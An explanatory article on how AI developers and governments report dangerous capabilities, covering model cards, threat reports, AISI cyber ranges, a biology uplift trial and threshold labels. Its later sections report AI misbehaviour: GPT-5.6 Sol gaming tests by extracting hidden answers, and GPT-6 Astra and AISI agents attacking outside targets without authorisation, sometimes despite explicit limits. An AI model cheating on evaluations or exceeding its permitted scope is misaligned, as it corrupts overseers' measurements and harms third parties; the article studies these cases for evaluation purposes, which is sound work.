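# How AI developers and governments report dangerous capabilities and threat actors

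## What the reports are and who writes them

AI developers publish reports on the harm their systems could do and on the people who have tried to misuse them. Governments publish similar reports, based partly on their own tests and partly on intelligence. Most of the reports cover large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can now also write software, operate a computer and work for hours without human input. These skills could let a model help someone break into a company's network, run a fraud in ten languages or work out how to make a biological weapon.

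The practice is recent, and OpenAI began publicly reporting misuse in February 2024, according to its October 2025 update, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes tests for dangerous abilities as a key part of developers' own safety policies, the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also reports little consistency in what developers tell readers about those tests.

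### Five kinds of document

Developers publish a *model report*, usually titled a system card or model card, with a new model to describe their tests and their view of the risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. It has chapters on training, safeguards and the three dangers that OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up the development of further AI. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the commentator Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI rating both models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. These ratings are *threshold labels*, risk categories that the developer defines for itself.

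The labels are based on *capability findings*, published claims that a system can or cannot do something dangerous. The GPT-6.2 card has both kinds. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the model ran code of the attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts against recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, up from 31.5% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But no model broke a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a similar distinction in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which treats the model as having capabilities that bear on known chemical and biological weapons, but not on novel ones.

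The developer holds nearly all the evidence, including the model itself, versions of it without safeguards, the test questions and the transcripts. Readers get only a summary, often with little detail. McCaslin and colleagues complain that model reports frequently omit basic details of method and that developers often rely on private tests with little documentation. One of their examples is OpenAI's report on o3, an earlier model. OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols into an open-ended one. The harder test may well be better, but outsiders can't compare the new score with the published ones without a proper account of the changes.

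Some of these omissions have a good reason, since a full description of a weapons test may help someone build a weapon. Several developers share many unpublished details of their tests with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions. Buying access to the model does not provide all the missing information. On its page *Path to Astra*, OpenAI noted that its results for Astra came from a special form of access called Daybreak Blue and not from the default product, so a customer who repeated the tests on the default product would be testing a different setup.

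A *threat report* deals with real users. The developer's investigators search account records for signs of abuse, close the accounts involved and write up some of the cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has eight case studies, seven of them about scams or covert influence operations, which are campaigns that hide who is behind them. The *threat actor* is the person, group or state body that investigators hold responsible for such activity, and *attribution* is the judgement that they are responsible. Investigators often track a cluster of activity under a code name, or *designator*, before or instead of naming anyone. The designators in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) begin with GTG.

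The prompts and account details mostly stay with the company. Investigators may release *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a server, which other defenders can use to look for the same intruder. Outsiders can probably check these more directly than any other part of a threat report. Each developer also sees only part of an actor's activity. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the web page that introduces the February report, that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and that an actor may use several AI models at different stages of an operation.

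Converting a count of cases into a frequency requires a *denominator*, the total from which the cases come. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases and gives four of them a likely Chinese origin. This does not mean that 40% of misuse likely comes from China, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and readers cannot know how many others its investigators left out or never noticed. The total that OpenAI gave in October 2025, more than 40 networks since February 2024, also lacks a denominator.

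In a *government test*, a public body runs the model itself. The latest used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built as its hardest hacking exercise. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The US security company SpecterOps helped AISI, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login. It had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator account that controls the research systems, and AISI had not planted a way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed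 runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

AISI has the records of the runs and had access to the models with their cyber safeguards off. Outsiders have only a blog post and a technical paper, and they could not simply repeat the exercise, because the versions on public sale have the safeguards on. AISI has less reason than OpenAI to make the product look good, though it presumably depends on OpenAI for access to the models without safeguards.

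An *intelligence threat assessment* is a government's published judgement of how likely and how serious a threat is. The US example is the Annual Threat Assessment. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which speaks for all the US intelligence agencies, announced the latest edition on 18 March 2026 in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). Because the agencies hold classified material, the public sees their conclusions with most of the evidence removed. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) pointed out that the 2026 edition skipped disinformation, and outsiders have little way to tell whether the agencies saw less of it or chose to leave it out.

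An *incident report* is written after a single event and describes what failed, in what order, and with what damage. Its author may be the victim, the developer whose model took part, or an outside investigator. The victim has the server logs and knows the losses, and the developer has the record of what the model did, but either may lack the other's information. Outsiders see only what the parties agree to release. The recent days-long failure of some online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions calls for such a report. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* attributes it in passing to "an AI-powered hack". That phrase could mean that a model found the way in, drafted one deceptive email, or ran the whole intrusion.

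### Capability, misuse and harm

These reports often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a system can do something (*capability*), that someone tried to use it for that purpose (*misuse*), and that damage followed (*harm*).

Suppose a developer builds a copy of a water company's network and lets its new model, with safeguards off, attack the copy. The model takes over the billing server in six out of ten runs. This is decent evidence that the model can carry out such an attack on that network under those conditions, but it isn't evidence that anyone has ever asked it to.

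A month later, the developer's investigators find that a user asked the public version of the model to map the network of a real water company. This is evidence of attempted misuse, but the investigators may find in the logs that the model refused, or that it gave the user a list of addresses that any free scanning tool produces in a minute. The following week, the company's billing system fails for two days. The harm is real and the timing suggests the user was responsible, but it does not establish that the user got in. The cause could be a botched software update or a different intruder who never used an AI model. Connecting the user to the failure would require the water company's server logs, which the developer does not have.

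People can do harm with AI models that have no remarkable capabilities. The first case in OpenAI's February 2026 report is about romance scams, which require fluent, patient messages that much older models could already write.

Even if investigators prove that the user caused the failure, he might have managed it without the model. *Uplift* is how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the tools available without it. A skilled intruder who would have got in the same afternoon without AI had almost no uplift. Authors define the word differently. McCaslin and colleagues quote a definition that compares how people perform a task with a model and with existing tools such as internet search, often in a randomised trial. Anthropic uses the word for the extra harm done with AI in real operations, which its investigators judge by speed, scale and depth. A real operation has no control group,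 so the investigators must estimate what would have happened without AI. A capability test may not measure uplift at all. Help Net Security notes that in Zero Energy, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

### Inflation, understatement and other distortions

*Inflation* means presenting a threat as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. In the invented case, a minister reads about the developer's test and tells parliament that AI is already attacking the nation's water supply.

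*Understatement* is the opposite error, in which the developer tests only the version with safeguards on and announces, for example, that its model cannot break into a water company. McCaslin and colleagues list this practice among the known faults of model reports because it makes the model look safer than it would be once a user finds a way around the safeguards. They also cite examples of companies in other industries reporting on their own products. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

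*Selective framing* is choosing true facts that point one way and leaving out those that point the other, as when the developer's press release mentions the six successful runs but not the four failures. A mild real example is the title of Engadget's article on Zero Energy, which gives only the fastest run's time of five hours. The median run took about 15 hours, which Engadget reports later in the article.

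*Personalisation* means building a finding around a named person, group, country or machine, and using character or intent in place of evidence. For example, a newspaper prints angry posts about water bills by the user who tried to map the network, and its readers conclude that he caused the failure. Writers do something similar when they explain a software test result by what the model "wanted".

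Readers could overstate or understate the result of Zero Energy. No human defenders watched the network, the safeguards were off, and a faulty router setting gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result therefore doesn't show that the public product can break into any well-run company, and Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against something close to that reading. But AISI presented the results as the models' minimum capability and thought that a bigger budget or a human guide could improve on them. The exercise gives a lower bound on what the models can do in a simulated network, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do against a company with a security team.

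### What rests on the record

McCaslin and colleagues argue that thorough reporting gives governments the evidence to avoid being either too cautious or not cautious enough. Officials act on this evidence, sometimes within days. In June 2026 OpenAI showed the US government its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the models could do. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised British organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Legislators need the same evidence, because a law that applies only to dangerous models requires a way to identify them.

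Intelligence assessments have more effect on spending and trade. The Director of National Intelligence presented the 2026 annual threat assessment to the House intelligence committee on 19 March (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, expects the document to press the US government to reconsider its cuts to research budgets and its investment in AI and chip manufacturing. By her account, the agencies also treat China as the most prominent competitor and advanced semiconductors as a main component of national power. Governments use such judgements to justify export controls on chips, so a mistake in an assessment can affect who is allowed to buy them.

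These findings affect which tools researchers can use. Much of their work is *dual use*, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A study of how a virus spreads may help someone design a vaccine or an outbreak, and people who look for software flaws may repair or exploit them. OpenAI tightened the default limits on GPT-6.2 because of its own cyber results. Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledged that the limits obstruct some legitimate research into vulnerabilities, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for security work that its rules permit. This tradeoff is reasonable if the findings behind the limits are sound, but if OpenAI inflated them, defenders have lost part of a useful tool for no benefit.

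## From test result to published capability finding

The limits on GPT-6.2 depend on test results, which depend on choices the testers make. The testers pick a harm they fear and build a task to represent it. They decide which tools the model gets and which safeguards stay on, choose people to compare it with, score the runs, and write down what they think the scores mean. Even if all of these choices are sensible and the final number is correct, readers who see only the number can draw a false conclusion.

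### Building a stand-in for the harm

Testers can't let a model attack a real company, so they build simulated ones. In April 2026 AISI used The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. It divided the attack into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

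Readers told only that 3 in 10 runs succeeded may assume the other seven made no progress. The steps in an attack are probably not equally hard or equally useful to an attacker, so readers told only that 22 of 32 were completed may wrongly assume the intruder controls two thirds of the network.

The network was also an easy target. AISI acknowledged that the network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that companies often have, and that the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The summary "AI takes over a corporate network" omits these conditions, so readers could think it applies to any company.

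A stand-in can also make a model look weaker than it is. The same version of Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. AISI warned against interpreting this as weakness against industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network.

Zero Energy, the later exercise, fixed some of these problems. Its machines had automated protection, but there were no people to respond, and AISI switched off one set of Windows defences that worked badly with the simulation software, as Help Net Security reported. It also lacked the neglected old systems that real companies accumulate. Peter Haigh of the NCSC noted that it may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. "Realistic" is therefore too vague a description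 of Zero Energy, which is easier to attack than a real company in some respects and harder in others.

The difficulty of the tasks matters as much as their realism. The security testing company Irregular gave OpenAI's models challenges on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 15% to 30% on the medium ones. A writer who cited only the easy challenges could accurately report that the new model is more than four times as successful as the old one, while a writer who cited only the medium ones could report that it is twice as successful.

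### Tools, budgets and safeguards

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so a cap on tokens limits how long a model can work on a problem. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap. AISI caps a separate set of shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens to compare old models with new ones.

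AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the lower cap understates what the models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate its measure of progress. The cap is therefore reasonable for tracking a trend, but not for estimating the worst a rich attacker could do. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost only $168, so many attackers could afford a much larger budget than a tight cap allows.

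AISI stated one result with its conditions. The wording is clumsy, but each clause prevents a misunderstanding. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided it has 2.5 million tokens per task and the tasks resemble those in AISI's set.

Testers must also decide whether to leave on *classifiers*, separate programs that watch a model's activity and block dangerous uses. AISI often turns them off, and OpenAI says they were off in one such test in order to measure the model's underlying capability. A report should include results with and without classifiers if possible, and must at least make clear whether they were on.

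### Compared with whom?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of uplift for novices in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

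The researchers had registered in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). The groups differ by only one person, though a newspaper could truthfully report that novices did slightly worse with AI. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a *95% confidence interval* from 0.24 to 2.62. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated trials. This one is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

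The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. With the success rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. "No significant difference" therefore mostly means that the trial was too small to show whether AI access made a difference.

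They then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A 95% *credible interval* contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right.) Someone could now write the opposite headline about the same trial, that AI makes amateurs 40% better at virus work.

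That headline has three problems. The analysis was *post hoc*, meaning that the researchers added it after low completion rates had weakened the planned one. This gives researchers more freedom to find a pattern, so post-hoc estimates deserve less trust, although the alternative models gave similar pooled results. The interval also includes 1, which would mean no effect. Finally, 1.42 is the estimate for a typical single task. The estimate for completing all three core tasks is 1.32, which would raise the internet group's completion rate from 6.6% to about 9%, or roughly two more people in every hundred.

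The results could also support a third headline. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored. In one task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference met that standard. But excluding everyone else weakens the protection random assignment gives against hidden differences between the groups.

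The results suggest that models of mid-2025 probably gave novices a modest benefit, and an average effect larger than about 2.6 times is unlikely. They do not show that AI is useless for this work. They also do not show that the participants could have run a whole project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A trial with trained biologists, or with the models of late 2026, could produce quite different results, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial as a worst-case estimate.

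Comparisons with humans are also less reliable than they look when a test has no human participants. AISI rates its shorter hacking tasks by how long an expert would need, but it timed people on only a little over a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The comparison is weakest at the top of the scale, where the newest models perform, because only six tasks take eight hours or more and AISI has few human timings for them.

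### Scoring the runs

In June 2026, scoring changed one test result by a factor of more than 20. METR, a nonprofit research group, gives models software tasks and estimates their *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR measures length by the time a human would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running.

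METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids, and so improves its score without solving the problem as intended. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

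| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the first figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral compromise. Long tasks were already scarce, with only five of METR's 228 tasks meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. With the runs discarded, the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time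 work.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The right way to score cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. For someone who wants to give the model a long project, a cheat should count as a failure. Someone worried about what the model can do when it breaks rules may learn something from the cheating, but copying a hidden answer is poor evidence that the model could do 270 hours' worth of programming.

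AISI counted the Zero Energy runs as solved despite the faulty router setting, which it disclosed. This is defensible because real intruders also exploit badly configured equipment, but it means that AISI and METR used different rules for what counts as a success.

Definitions of cheating also differ. AISI counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to achieve the task's goal. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs on AISI's hacking tests and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Readers can't compare these rates with METR's, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

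METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgement may well be right, but it came mostly from evidence outside METR's own test, and a reader who saw it printed beside "11.3 hours" would probably assume it came mostly from that test.

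### What ten runs can support

In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer *checkpoint* (saved version) of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10. The measured success rate had doubled in a month, but ten runs give only a rough idea of how often the model would succeed in a thousand, because it can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to express that uncertainty for a count of successes. For a success rate *p* in *n* runs, the 95% interval is

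(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This gives an interval of about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10, and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. The intervals overlap from 31% to 60%, so both versions could have the same true success rate, such as 45%.

Comparing the two versions directly is fairer than checking for overlap, which doesn't prove that they are equal. If they were equally good and 9 of the 20 runs succeeded, as happened here, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time, so the two counts are weak evidence of improvement. AISI had better evidence from Cooling Tower, which the newer version solved in 3 of 10 runs and the earlier one had failed to finish.

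All these intervals measure only random variation between runs. A hundred more runs would narrow them but would not show how the model would perform against active defenders. AISI repeated in May that its ranges were small, undefended networks to which the attacker already had access, and that its evidence did not show how well these abilities would carry over to defended networks.

Small samples are better at showing that something is possible than at measuring how often it happens. One complete run shows that a model can finish The Last Ones, but ten failures in ten runs are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 28%. An attacker may also be able to try again. At a true success rate of 30%, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, though on a real network the first failure might alert someone. A developer therefore needs many more runs to report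 that its model can't do something than to report that it can.

Model rankings are fragile for the same reason. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's first result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI's post later in May gave GPT-5.5 as 3 of 10. Whatever the reason for the change, a difference of one run moved GPT-5.5 from just behind the first version of Mythos Preview to a tie with it.

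By then the newer version, which had the same name, had scored 6 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of the dispute over the model to the difference between versions, since some people had tested an early version close to GPT-5.5 and others the stronger one that Anthropic released to selected partners. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 12 of 12 on Zero Energy, but the Wilson interval for even that perfect score extends down to about 76%.

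### An unprompted attack in simulation

Almost all of these conditions matter in a result that AISI published in September 2026. The test measured *propensity*, which is slightly different from capability. It looked at how often the model would attack outsiders when nobody had asked it to, whereas in The Last Ones the testers told the model to attack.

The worry came from a routine hacking test in July, run with live internet access, in which some of AISI's own agents acted against people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI found such behaviour in 10 of 122 runs, including one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that AISI saw a possible contributing cause in the agents' instructions, which had not spelled out how they could use the internet.

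Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, recreated the situation without a real network. A *supply-chain attack* is tampering with software that the target relies on, usually along with many other people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the main result: GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

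The 29.2% is the rate at which the model attacked someone in scenarios designed to bring out that behaviour, not in ordinary tasks. AISI used a language model to write the 100 scenarios and gave it guidance on which kinds of situation to include. In each scenario, earlier attempts at a hard security exercise had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. This is a sensible way to study a rare failure. The comparison between Astra and Sol is probably more informative than either rate alone, because AISI used the same kind of scenario for both.

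The wording of the instructions had a large effect. In the main runs, the instructions listed the networks the model could attack. For ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, AISI added a line stating that anything not on the list was out of scope. Unsanctioned actions against outside targets fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The Wilson intervals, about 39–65% and 3–19%, are far apart, unlike those for Mythos Preview. The runs are not fully independent because AISI ran each scenario five times, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance.

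That drop suggests that much of the behaviour depended on an ambiguity that a single sentence mostly removed. But 4 in 49 is still a worrying rate after an explicit limit, especially for a system that companies may run thousands of times. The phrase "despite being told not to", in Help Net Security's title, describes those four runs much better than it describes the 29.2%.

Help Net Security wrote that Astra "completed" an attack in 29.2% of runs, but Souly and colleagues counted runs in which Astra reached the stage of trying to deliver harmful code, including some in which the simulated owner of the software blocked the attempt.

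Some test conditions could make the number too high as a guide to real use and others too low, and nobody can combine these effects to work out a real-world rate. The cyber classifiers were off, and AISI thinks they would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. Some runs used up their budget before reaching the last stage, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. Other language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated the outside world and sometimes made mistakes. Souly and colleagues believe that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation may have caused some of its behaviour, though they still find the behaviour concerning.

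AISI concluded only that GPT-6 Astra may attempt actions that cause real harm, and may do so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A writer who wants to cite the percentage can include its main conditions in one sentence: "With its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code to outsiders in 29% of simulated runs that AISI had designed to bring out that behaviour."

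## Threshold labels and phrases such as "cannot rule out"

OpenAI and Anthropic both have policies that link levels of capability to safeguards. Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which the company introduces stricter protections if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. A threshold label is therefore partly a claim about the model and partly a decision about how to handle it. This causes confusion when a company has good reason to act before it knows what the model can do.

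### The definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is *High* if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and *Critical* if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find *zero-days* (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks for them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

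Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks. It has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones, which resemble OpenAI's but differ in important details:

| Label | Who gets the help | What the model lets them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
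| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or (working alone) complete the full production cycle of a regulated or novel biological one | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Design and deploy a novel weapon, with the model replacing one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |

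The baselines in the last column differ. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet as it was during their trial, which is a more demanding comparison than OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021. A new model could help novices much more than the 2021 tools did and still add nothing to what they can get from other current models.

OpenAI's labels also describe the model without its safeguards, so "Critical" does not mean that the product on sale is critically dangerous. OpenAI's December 2023 *Preparedness Framework* tracked risk levels before and after mitigation, so an older report may give either level.

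### How scores become a label

OpenAI runs automated tests on each model that the framework covers. For each test, it sets an *indicative threshold* in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the capability. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper tests. The group uses what OpenAI calls holistic judgment, so no single score determines the label.

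The biology chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much judgement this can involve. OpenAI used four tests of knowledge useful in a laboratory to assess whether Astra was High. These are the results of three of them:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
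| Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model that declines a question may know the answer, and someone who got around its safeguards could extract it. This makes the adjusted score an upper bound. The hands-on test has 60 questions, so Astra's scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra passed the threshold only when refusals were counted as correct. The adjustment seems fair in this case, since Astra was right on about 86% of the questions it answered. But a model can also get a higher danger score by refusing more often, and OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in Astra's scores mostly to its safety training.

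Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, but OpenAI said that two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. It concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High, and that laboratory studies might change this conclusion. Yet OpenAI begins the same chapter by stating that Astra *reaches* the High level in biology. A journalist could accurately quote either statement, but the two would give readers quite different ideas of how much OpenAI knows.

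Anthropic does not fix threshold scores in advance. It acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and it relies on arguments about all the evidence. This avoids false precision but makes its decisions harder for outsiders to predict or check.

The two companies have also dealt with doubt in opposite ways. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much like the one that crossing the threshold would have required. OpenAI, unsure about its model's biological capabilities, applied the "High" label. A reader who sees only "not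 crossed" and "High" would take them as findings of safety and danger, and would not know that both companies were uncertain.

### OpenAI's wording from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, a product that could operate a computer, a precautionary High label for biology in July 2025. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, the High label for Astra, a newer model, was still a precaution rather than a firm finding.

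In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal score on a set of hacking puzzles had already risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Particle News. HackerNoob.tips (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 23 January that the company would reach High "soon". The puzzle scores are evidence of a trend, but they come from earlier models and do not measure what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

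The wording about Astra changed twice in less than four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability. It cited internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments, but gave no scores. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. "May meet" sounds slightly more affirmative than "cannot rule out", but the post reported no new capability results, only new information about safeguards and delays to training.

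OpenAI did provide new evidence with the designation of 1 September. It reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it discovered and used two zero-days. In separate tests led by experts, it built an attack that broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

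These results are strong evidence that Astra can write zero-day attacks against well-defended software. They are weaker evidence that it meets the rest of the definition, which requires success against "many" critical systems and at "all severity levels". OpenAI's summary also replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which seems to allow some human help. The designation is reasonable but depends on how OpenAI interprets words such as "many" and "hardened". For example, OpenAI also rated the GPT-6.2 models Critical, although the GPT-6.2 card reports a test in which no model broke a fully protected target.

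The choice between "cannot rule out" and "Critical" also affects what OpenAI must do. Its framework requires it to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it announced plans to change the framework, and two weeks later it designated Astra using the 2025 definition.

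### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

"Cannot rule out" describes the tests as much as the model. There are four possible situations:

| | The tests could have shown the capability | The tests could not have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is present | The developer finds it | The developer misses it |
| The capability is absent | The developer has good grounds to rule it out | The developer sees the same results as if it had missed the capability |

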